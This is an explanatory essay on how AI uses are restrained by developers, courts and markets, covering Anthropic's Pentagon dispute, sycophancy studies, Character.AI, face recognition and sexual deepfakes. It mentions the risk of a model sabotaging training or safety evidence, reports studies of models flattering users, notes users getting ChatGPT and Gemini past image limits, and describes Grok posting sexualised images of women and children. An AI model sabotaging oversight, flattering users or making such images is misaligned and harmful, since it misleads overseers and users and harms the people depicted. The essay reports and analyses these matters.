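Anthropic is right that a model can be dangerous even if only the company uses it. Internal use keeps the model away from criminals, but the company's own researchers may still give it a great deal of work, including work on its successor. Anthropic identifies sabotage as a particular danger, because a model could interfere with how the company trains the next one, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether it is safe. Someone could also steal the model's weights. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant risks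 beyond those of its public models. It also plans to log and analyse all its critical development work once models can greatly accelerate AI research.

Keeping a model for internal use may not slow AI development either. A company that lets a powerful model do its research and sells nothing could advance faster than before, but it would lack the customers and independent testers who might have found the model's faults. The public would lose the model's benefits while the company kept them, though narrower products would give the public some of them back. Stopping training would not make existing models safer, but it would keep the company from building a successor that was even harder to control.

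### Refusing the US military

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a developer refuses a government customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in August 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for commercial customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

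In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to use Claude only within the law would not have removed that concern.

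Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the same day, but the company covers military uses in separate terms, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

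Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Congress had created the label in 2010 to address the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military.

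Accounts conflict on the terms of the classified-network deal that OpenAI announced hours later. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics cited by Axios said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. In an internal memo reported by The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. If the critics are right, Anthropic's refusal may have affected which company supplied the military more than what the military could do with AI.

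Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the law on supply chain risk. An email from a senior official also counted against the government. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the official wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin's ruling permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

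But Anthropic lost the case in Washington. That case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

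Katsas's reasoning could affect other developers. Anthropic cannot change a model that the military is already running, but it decides how to train the next one. If that control over training is enough to make a supplier a security risk, any developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks could face the same label.

The case for the government is that officials who answer to the public should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument for letting the department replace Claude, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker one for telling contractors to stop using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

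On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, while the California ruling against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott remains in force.

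### What the refusal cost and what it earned

The dispute produced unusually detailed evidence of what restraint can cost, because Anthropic had to show the courts how the government's measures had harmed it. Most of the figures are the company's own, and some are forecasts.

| Cost or reward | Evidence | Did the refusal cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Defense Department work | The department cancelled its contracts, including an agreement worth up to $200 million | Yes, but $200 million was a ceiling and not a guaranteed sum |
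| Loss of civilian government work | The Treasury, the State Department and others cut off Claude within days | Yes, through the president's order, until the court suspended it |
| Loss of business from a partner | A partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract | Very probably, through the government's measures |
| Doubts among business customers | More than 100 contacted Anthropic about the measures | Yes, but the number who left is unknown |
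| Loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue | Anthropic's forecast if all the measures stayed in force | Not a measured loss |
| Rise to the top of Apple's App Store charts | Claude's rank in the days after the refusal | Unknown, since the two only coincided |

The lost sale was a small part of the threatened cost. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars in 2026 alone. That forecast included losing 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the department. Nearly all the difference came from the government's response, and Lin's injunction blocked much of that response.

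It is also unclear how much of that response was due to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. Lin found that the government had failed to show it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing a security concern, and Hegseth first threatened the label after the disagreement became public. On this view, the government acted mainly because Anthropic had criticised it openly. The government maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without making any public statements.

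Other developers have a practical reason to care which account is correct. If Lin is right, a developer could lose much less by refusing a use quietly. But a quiet refusal gives rivals no example to follow and legislators no reason to look at the issue.

Companies that had refused nothing were also harmed. Trade associations told the California court that their members, who sell technology to the government, had lost contracts and had partnerships frozen. Some had to work out whether products they had made with Claude's help still complied with the rules.

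There is much less evidence that Anthropic benefited from the refusal. Claude's place at the top of a download chart doesn't show how many people installed it, and new users of a free app may never pay. Some people may have installed Claude because they admired the refusal, and others because they had seen its name in the headlines that week. To separate these effects, a researcher would need daily downloads for Claude and similar apps, and a way to compare people who knew why Anthropic was in the news with people who didn't.

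Restraint might also help a company recruit. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating AI's risks openly. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. This suggests goodwill among people Anthropic might want to hire, but it doesn't show that any of them applied to work there, and they were partly concerned about their own freedom to speak.

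Anthropic also had some protection that other developers might lack, because the government still wanted its best model. On 17 April, seven weeks after the president's order, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. A company whose product was easier to replace would have had less bargaining power, and might not have been able to pursue two lawsuits against the government.

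## Leaving AI's uses to markets and dispersed knowledge

Officials who ban a use of AI and companies that refuse to sell AI for a particular use have to judge what people will do with a model, often before anyone has tried it. People who favour leaving the choice to markets doubt that any small group can judge this well. They would let people try a technology, keep what works and deal with harm when it appears.

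### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for markets over central planning in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Nobody knows every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, so a planner can't find the best plan by logic alone. Separate people hold fragments of this knowledge, and the fragments often contradict one another.

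Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts. He was more concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are about to sail half empty, which a shipper knows, or which house is briefly for sale, which an estate agent knows. Officials can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave decisions that depend on this knowledge to the "man on the spot".

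That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which prices can convey. Hayek's example is tin. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Manufacturers who know nothing about the cause use less tin or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer, and its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though only a handful know what made tin scarcer.

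In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that competition reveals facts nobody knew beforehand, much as people hold a race because they don't know who will win. A firm learns whether its idea is any good by offering it for sale. Many firms will be disappointed, and Hayek thought this was essential to the process, because losses give people a reason to stop and the success of a few forces others to copy them.

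Much like Hayek's central planner, a developer that releases a general-purpose model lacks the local knowledge needed to foresee all its uses. A clinic's receptionist may know, when the developer doesn't, that the clinic's appointment letters confuse older patients, and can find out in an afternoon whether the model writes clearer ones.

But whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a scientific question that specialists can test, and the receptionist has no special ability to answer it. Hayek's argument is therefore a stronger reason to decentralise decisions about everyday uses than decisions about dangerous capabilities.

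Hayek also admitted that nobody can test his theory directly in the cases that matter, because an observer would already have to know everything worth discovering to measure how much of it competition had found. He thought people could only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he believed history clearly favoured competition. For AI, researchers can at least check whether the conditions competition needs are present.

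### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, now a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, turns this outlook into a rule for new technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer 2016). He argues that governments should allow experiments by default, and that anyone who wants to stop one in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first prove that their product is harmless. He mainly objects that basing policy on worst-case scenarios also prevents best-case ones. Officials may underrate that loss because nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt product would have helped.

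Thierer doesn't expect markets to correct every harm, so he also relies on social pressure, education, voluntary standards and the courts. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) preferred America's "try-first" approach to Europe's "regulate-first" one. He wanted US states to punish harmful uses of AI after they occur, under general laws, and federal bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls for light-touch regulation rather than none.

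Thierer makes an exception for harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, for example. The gravest AI risks fit this description only in part. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but experts disagree about how probable it is and how soon it could happen. Thierer's list doesn't settle what to do about a danger that meets only some of the tests, so two people who accept his rule can still disagree about frontier AI.

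He objects to precaution that governments impose on everyone, but he thinks precaution may be far wiser when a family or business chooses it for itself. Someone can therefore believe in permissionless innovation and still approve of OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine.

### What market correction needs

Markets can correct mistakes in several ways. Customers leave a seller that disappoints them, and others hear about it. Injured people sue. Insurers charge riskier firms more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 clinics using a diagnostic tool faces a $1 million claim each year. An insurer needs about $1,000 a year from each clinic to cover the claims. A tool that halved the risk would save each clinic about $500 a year, giving it a reason to prefer that tool without understanding how either one works. The premium has the same role as the price of tin in Hayek's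 example.

However, the market route depends partly on law, because the insurer can't set this premium unless it knows who would have to pay for an injury. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers need clear liability rules before they can price AI risk, and that making those rules is a job for public authorities.

Whether leaving AI's uses to markets works also depends on the market. Buyers must be able to judge quality, undo their mistakes and turn to other sellers, and the harm must fall on the people who made the choice.

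AI meets these conditions in some markets and not in others. A programmer can run a model's code and see whether it works, though hidden flaws may take longer to find. Hospitals had more trouble judging a tool that the health-software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Hospitals are expert buyers with a strong interest in choosing well, yet they couldn't tell from Epic's figures how well the tool would work.

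### When customers prefer flattery

Advice is harder to judge than code, because a user may like an answer for the same reason it is bad, such as its approval of what they did. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

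They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, after publishing their plan for analysing the results. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the responses more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

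Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased, even though short conversations with those chatbots made people's views more extreme.

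A developer that relied on ratings and repeat business would therefore learn to build models that flatter users. Both studies measured reactions to short conversations, so they don't show that customers will keep paying for flattery for years. Some people may learn to distrust a model that keeps giving them bad advice. But they have to find out that the advice was bad, and someone who follows it and never makes up with a friend may never do so.

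OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on 25 April 2025. People soon posted absurd examples of the model's praise online, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

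Within days, public criticism corrected the flattery that user ratings had encouraged. It worked that fast because the flattery was obvious enough to show in a screenshot. The milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues tested would be less likely to cause an outcry, since the people who receive it tend to like it.

### Harm to outsiders and lasting mistakes

As voice cloning showed, the victim may have no part in the sale, and in some cases there is no sale. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on firms such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the US. The companies had not yet released the models, so no customer could have prevented the attacks by choosing a safer product.

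Liability can make the company that caused this cost pay some of it. Hugging Face can identify the attack and afford a lawyer, but a person whose records leak may never learn which company was responsible. If a developer creates a risk of catastrophe for everyone, the price its customers pay doesn't include that risk.

Trial and error also depends on each error staying small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each business that tries a new AI system has a 2% chance of discovering a valuable use. An official who can run only 20 trials has about a one-in-three chance of discovering any, while 10,000 businesses would discover about 200. That is a strong argument for letting many people experiment, but suppose each trial also has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 0.2% for the official's trials and 63% for the businesses' trials.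 The 200 discoveries are easily worth that risk if the disaster is one business going bankrupt, but not if it is an epidemic.

### Character.AI

Companion apps, which let people chat with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, are an example of market discovery. Millions of people turned out to want them, though no planner had asked for them. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded, opened its app to the public in 2022 and had about 20 million monthly users by 2025.

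Many of those users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who she said had become dependent on one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. That September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children.

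In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's sale announcement, the service will keep running, but the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

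The company ended open-ended chat for minors more because of courts, regulators and the press than because of customers. The app was popular with the people it was harming. Teenagers attached to a character would lose it by switching to a rival app, and parents, who might have objected, often didn't know what their children were doing. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. It came a year after Garcia's lawsuit and about two weeks after California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. Because these pressures overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed.

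Thierer could fairly point out that Garcia sued under general law, without waiting for a statute on AI, and that this is how he expects correction to work. But it was slow, as the restriction took effect 21 months after Setzer's death.

The company's value collapsed from more than $1 billion to about 3% of that. Legal costs, competition from general chatbots and the expense of serving users who pay nothing could all have contributed, and the sale price doesn't show how much each mattered. The bankruptcy is therefore not clear evidence that the market penalized an unsafe product.

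Liability also works less well when a company can go bankrupt. If a company with $32 million in assets and no insurance causes $100 million of harm, its victims can recover at most about a third of their losses. A start-up that knows this has less reason to be careful than a company with more to lose. Requiring insurance would help, but it would give government another job.

### Acemoglu's reading of Hayek

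Switching also becomes harder if only a few companies supply the models. In Project Syndicate in June 2023, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu interpreted Hayek's essay as an argument for decentralisation in general, of which markets are only one form.

Acemoglu first considered whether AI might make central planning work after all. He doubted it, partly because much of the knowledge Hayek described can't be turned into data. He also thought a planner's power would be dangerous even if the planner's information were perfect, since miscalculation wasn't why Stalin starved millions of Ukrainians.

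Acemoglu was more worried that AI would centralise information within a market economy. Google and Microsoft were leading AI development, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from a single model. People who value decentralisation for Hayek's reasons might then need regulation to protect it. Hayek's essay gives this reading some support by describing monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition.

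Defenders of markets reply that compliance costs favour large companies, and Thierer quotes the line "paperwork favors the powerful". Others see open-weight models as the better protection against concentration, because a business can run one without depending on the company that trained it. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) accuses an alliance of foreign policy hawks and safety activists of trying to take that option away.

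The market has so far been less concentrated than Acemoglu feared. At least three companies compete at the frontier, and open-weight models are only months behind. A customer who dislikes one company's model can usually find another. But this choice doesn't help much if every company trains its models on the same kind of user ratings and the models all learn to flatter users as a result.

The reply about paperwork also has exceptions. A rule that lets customers take their chat history to a competitor would probably help small firms by making it easier to switch.

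### How institutions set the pace

A market that corrects its mistakes still needs time to do so, and the faster AI changes people's lives, the less time it has. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do.

Kapoor and colleagues chart views about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies believe in the potential and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people focus on the bottlenecks and want AI to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this can block progress, as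 when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think too few people take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as their main example. Optimists say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are the bottleneck, but ask whether regulators could speed them up, for instance by allowing more testing through computer simulation.

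Relying on markets to discover AI's uses is somewhat safer when institutions adopt it slowly. A hospital that tries out a tool for a year before relying on it has time to notice if the tool misses most cases of sepsis. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. This fits Hayek's view of local knowledge, because people who run hospitals know things about patients that people at an AI lab don't.

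But no hospital board or professional body has to approve a companion app before a teenager installs it. Slow adoption also could not have prevented the attacks that MacCarthy and Beier describe, which began inside the labs.

AI could also advance faster than institutions can adapt if it took over the research that produces better AI. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work.

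They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they emphasize making society resilient more than restricting access to models. If they are right about availability, a developer that holds back will usually delay a use, giving others time, rather than prevent it.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose using competition to improve regulation itself. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical ability to write good rules for AI, while companies that write their own are making choices about values that belong to the public. Their scheme divides the work:

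1. The government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can meet the goal.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence.

Regulators all have to meet the government's goal, so they compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they provide. One regulator might analyse data from a company's cars to detect dangerous driving before it causes a crash. If this were cheaper than inspecting the cars by hand, that regulator would win customers, and others would have to find an equally good method. The government would not need to know in advance which method was best.

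Hadfield and Clark also apply the scheme to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to see what dangerous help it can be made to give. A panel of experts would license only companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The panel would update its requirements as attacks and testing methods improved.

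A developer may choose the regulator that demands the least of it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of revoking a regulator's licence to prevent such leniency. The threat works only if the government has the expertise to recognise a bad regulator and the will to shut it down. Several regulators must also be able to stay in business, which may be difficult with only a handful of frontier developers to serve.

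Results are also much easier to measure for cars than for weapons. A government can count crashes, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which red-teaming company was careless. It has to trust the panel's judgement of the tests, so it faces the problem of choosing the right experts, which Hayek noted in 1945.

Hadfield and Andrew Freedman describe a version that works through incentives. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the idea. Under a bill in Ohio, a developer that submitted to checks by a licensed verifier would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, though someone suing it could try to rebut that presumption. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, and large customers could refuse to buy from anyone else. These incentives would matter most to established companies with assets to protect. A start-up with little to lose in court could skip verification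 unless the law made it a condition of selling.

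## Face search and sexual deepfakes, where all three routes were tried

Laws, developer restraint and market pressure have all been tried on two AI capabilities that harm people who never chose to use them. Face search takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of that person, often with a name attached. Sexual deepfakes show real people naked or in sexual situations without their consent. Cases such as Italy's block of ChatGPT and the collapse of Character.AI are hard to compare because the technologies differ. Following one capability at a time removes some of those differences.

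### Google and Facebook withhold face search

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference that the company had built face search and decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped. In early 2017 Facebook engineers tested a smartphone mounted on a baseball cap that could name the people in front of the wearer, as Kashmir Hill later reported in the New York Times. Facebook already suggested names for friends in its users' photos, but it never let users identify strangers.

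Smaller companies then offered face search. In 2016 a Russian start-up released FindFace, which matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. PimEyes, which began in Poland in 2017, sells face searches of the open web to anyone for about $30 a month. Its owner told the New York Times in 2023 that the site held nearly 3 billion faces and ran about 118,000 searches a day.

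Clearview AI started in New York, also in 2017. It copied photographs from Facebook and other sites without permission and sold searches to the police. When the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Clearview said it had more than 3 billion images and over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Google and Facebook demanded that it stop taking pictures from their services, but it carried on. By March 2023 it claimed 30 billion images, and its chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches.

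So a substitute took about five years to appear in Russia and six or more elsewhere. Google's restraint shouldn't get credit for all of that delay, because a small company might not have been able to build a good face search in 2011 whatever Google did. Face recognition became far more accurate during the 2010s, and researchers published much of what they learned.

The restraint probably had a larger effect on how many people used face search. A free version inside Google or Facebook would have been available to billions of people and would probably have drawn far more than 118,000 searches a day. Facebook could also have used private photos and verified names that Clearview could not reach. Replacement was therefore nearly complete for police forces and for anyone determined enough to pay, but low for the general public.

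Even that gap may be closing. In 2024 two Harvard students used PimEyes with Meta's camera glasses to identify strangers on the street, much as Facebook's engineers had done with the cap. The Information reported in May 2025 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was again working on face recognition for its glasses.

### Three companies stop selling to the police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its Rekognition software on 10 June. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology.

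The companies' promises have lasted unevenly:

- **IBM** signed a contract worth £54.7 million with the British Home Office in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching. It said that this was consistent with its promise, which covered general-purpose products and mass surveillance.
- **Amazon** extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, though the official description did not say whether it would match faces.
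- **Microsoft** kept its bar and in May 2024 applied it to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service.

These halts did little to limit what police could buy. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview had sold far more face recognition to police than the three companies that withdrew, and they kept selling it. In the earlier formula, the harm from the three companies' own supply (*h*) was small and the replacement rate was high.

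In 2019 Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on its cameras. That restraint lasted about six years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

### City bans and how police got round them

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to forbid its police and other departments to use face recognition. Boston and several other cities followed, and in 2020 Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Some governments later loosened their bans or let them expire. Virginia stopped local police from using the technology in 2021 and let them resume with restrictions a year later. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police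 body cameras expired in January 2023.

A city can restrict face searches by its own police but not by neighbouring forces. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run face searches at least five times since the city's ban, without getting a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, got at least 13 searches through a neighbouring department. In 2025 the newspaper reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for two years, and that dozens of arrests had followed, although the city's rules allowed only searches for specific suspects.

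Officers evaded the bans in these cases, but the known numbers for San Francisco and Austin are small. New York, which has no ban and about ten times San Francisco's population, used face recognition in at least 22,000 cases in roughly three years, according to police figures that campaigners obtained. San Francisco's count omits any requests that officers did not record. Even so, the ban probably prevented far more searches than officers outsourced. City bans also do not bind federal agents. In June 2025, 404 Media reported that immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by their faces.

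### Fines that Clearview did not pay

European regulators penalized the supplier, Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for collecting Europeans' faces without a legal basis. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, bringing these penalties to €95.7 million. Clearview said it had no offices or customers in the EU and was not subject to EU law. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria, saying that regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and orders.

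Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview a further £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that British law did not apply to a service used only by foreign police. But a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back.

Regulators had more success with users and with companies they could reach. Sweden fined its own police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim under an Illinois law on biometric data, then shut down its photo-tagging system in November 2021 and deleted more than a billion people's face templates. A 2022 settlement under the same law bars Clearview from selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the US. When Clearview settled a separate class action in 2025, it could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the people in its database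 a 23% stake in the company, which means they gain if Clearview grows.

| Route | What it did | How fast | What remained available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook withhold | Kept face search from billions of users | Before any rival sold it | PimEyes for anyone, Clearview for police |
| Vendors stop police sales | Removed three minor suppliers | Four days in June 2020 | The specialist suppliers |
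| City bans | Stopped most known police searches in those cities | San Francisco acted before the press exposed Clearview | Searches by neighbouring forces and federal agents |
| Fines and lawsuits | Closed most of Clearview's private US market | First large fines two years after the exposure | Clearview's database and police sales |
| Market discovery | Found paying customers for face search | Five to six years after Google held back | Both services, since people in the databases are not the customers |

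### Most developers refuse sexual deepfakes, and small services sell them

OpenAI, Google and most other large developers do not allow their image generators to make sexual pictures of real people, though Wired reported in December 2025 that some users had got ChatGPT and Gemini to alter pictures of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Anyone who wanted explicit images still had to go elsewhere, mostly to small "nudify" services that exist for this purpose. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023.

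The number of victims is harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Some victims never find out, and others may be mistaken about how an image was made.

Women in public life are frequent targets. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Of those 50, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. Most of the links were indirect, such as a politician's biography next to an advertisement for a nudify tool. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women.

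### Grok

In the winter of 2025–26 a large developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, entered this market. Its chatbot, Grok, has a public account on Musk's social network, X. In late December users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted Grok's posts using data from an analytics company. Grok published more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million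 images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images over the period. Its figure is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing only for random sampling error, the true figure would be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

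A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images, mostly from the week before the peak. The three groups used different definitions and dates, but all found that very roughly half of Grok's images were of this kind.

None of these totals is a count of non-consensual deepfakes. The center included swimwear, and it did not examine the original photographs or establish consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some users were editing pictures of themselves or of people who do not exist. The counts also miss everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

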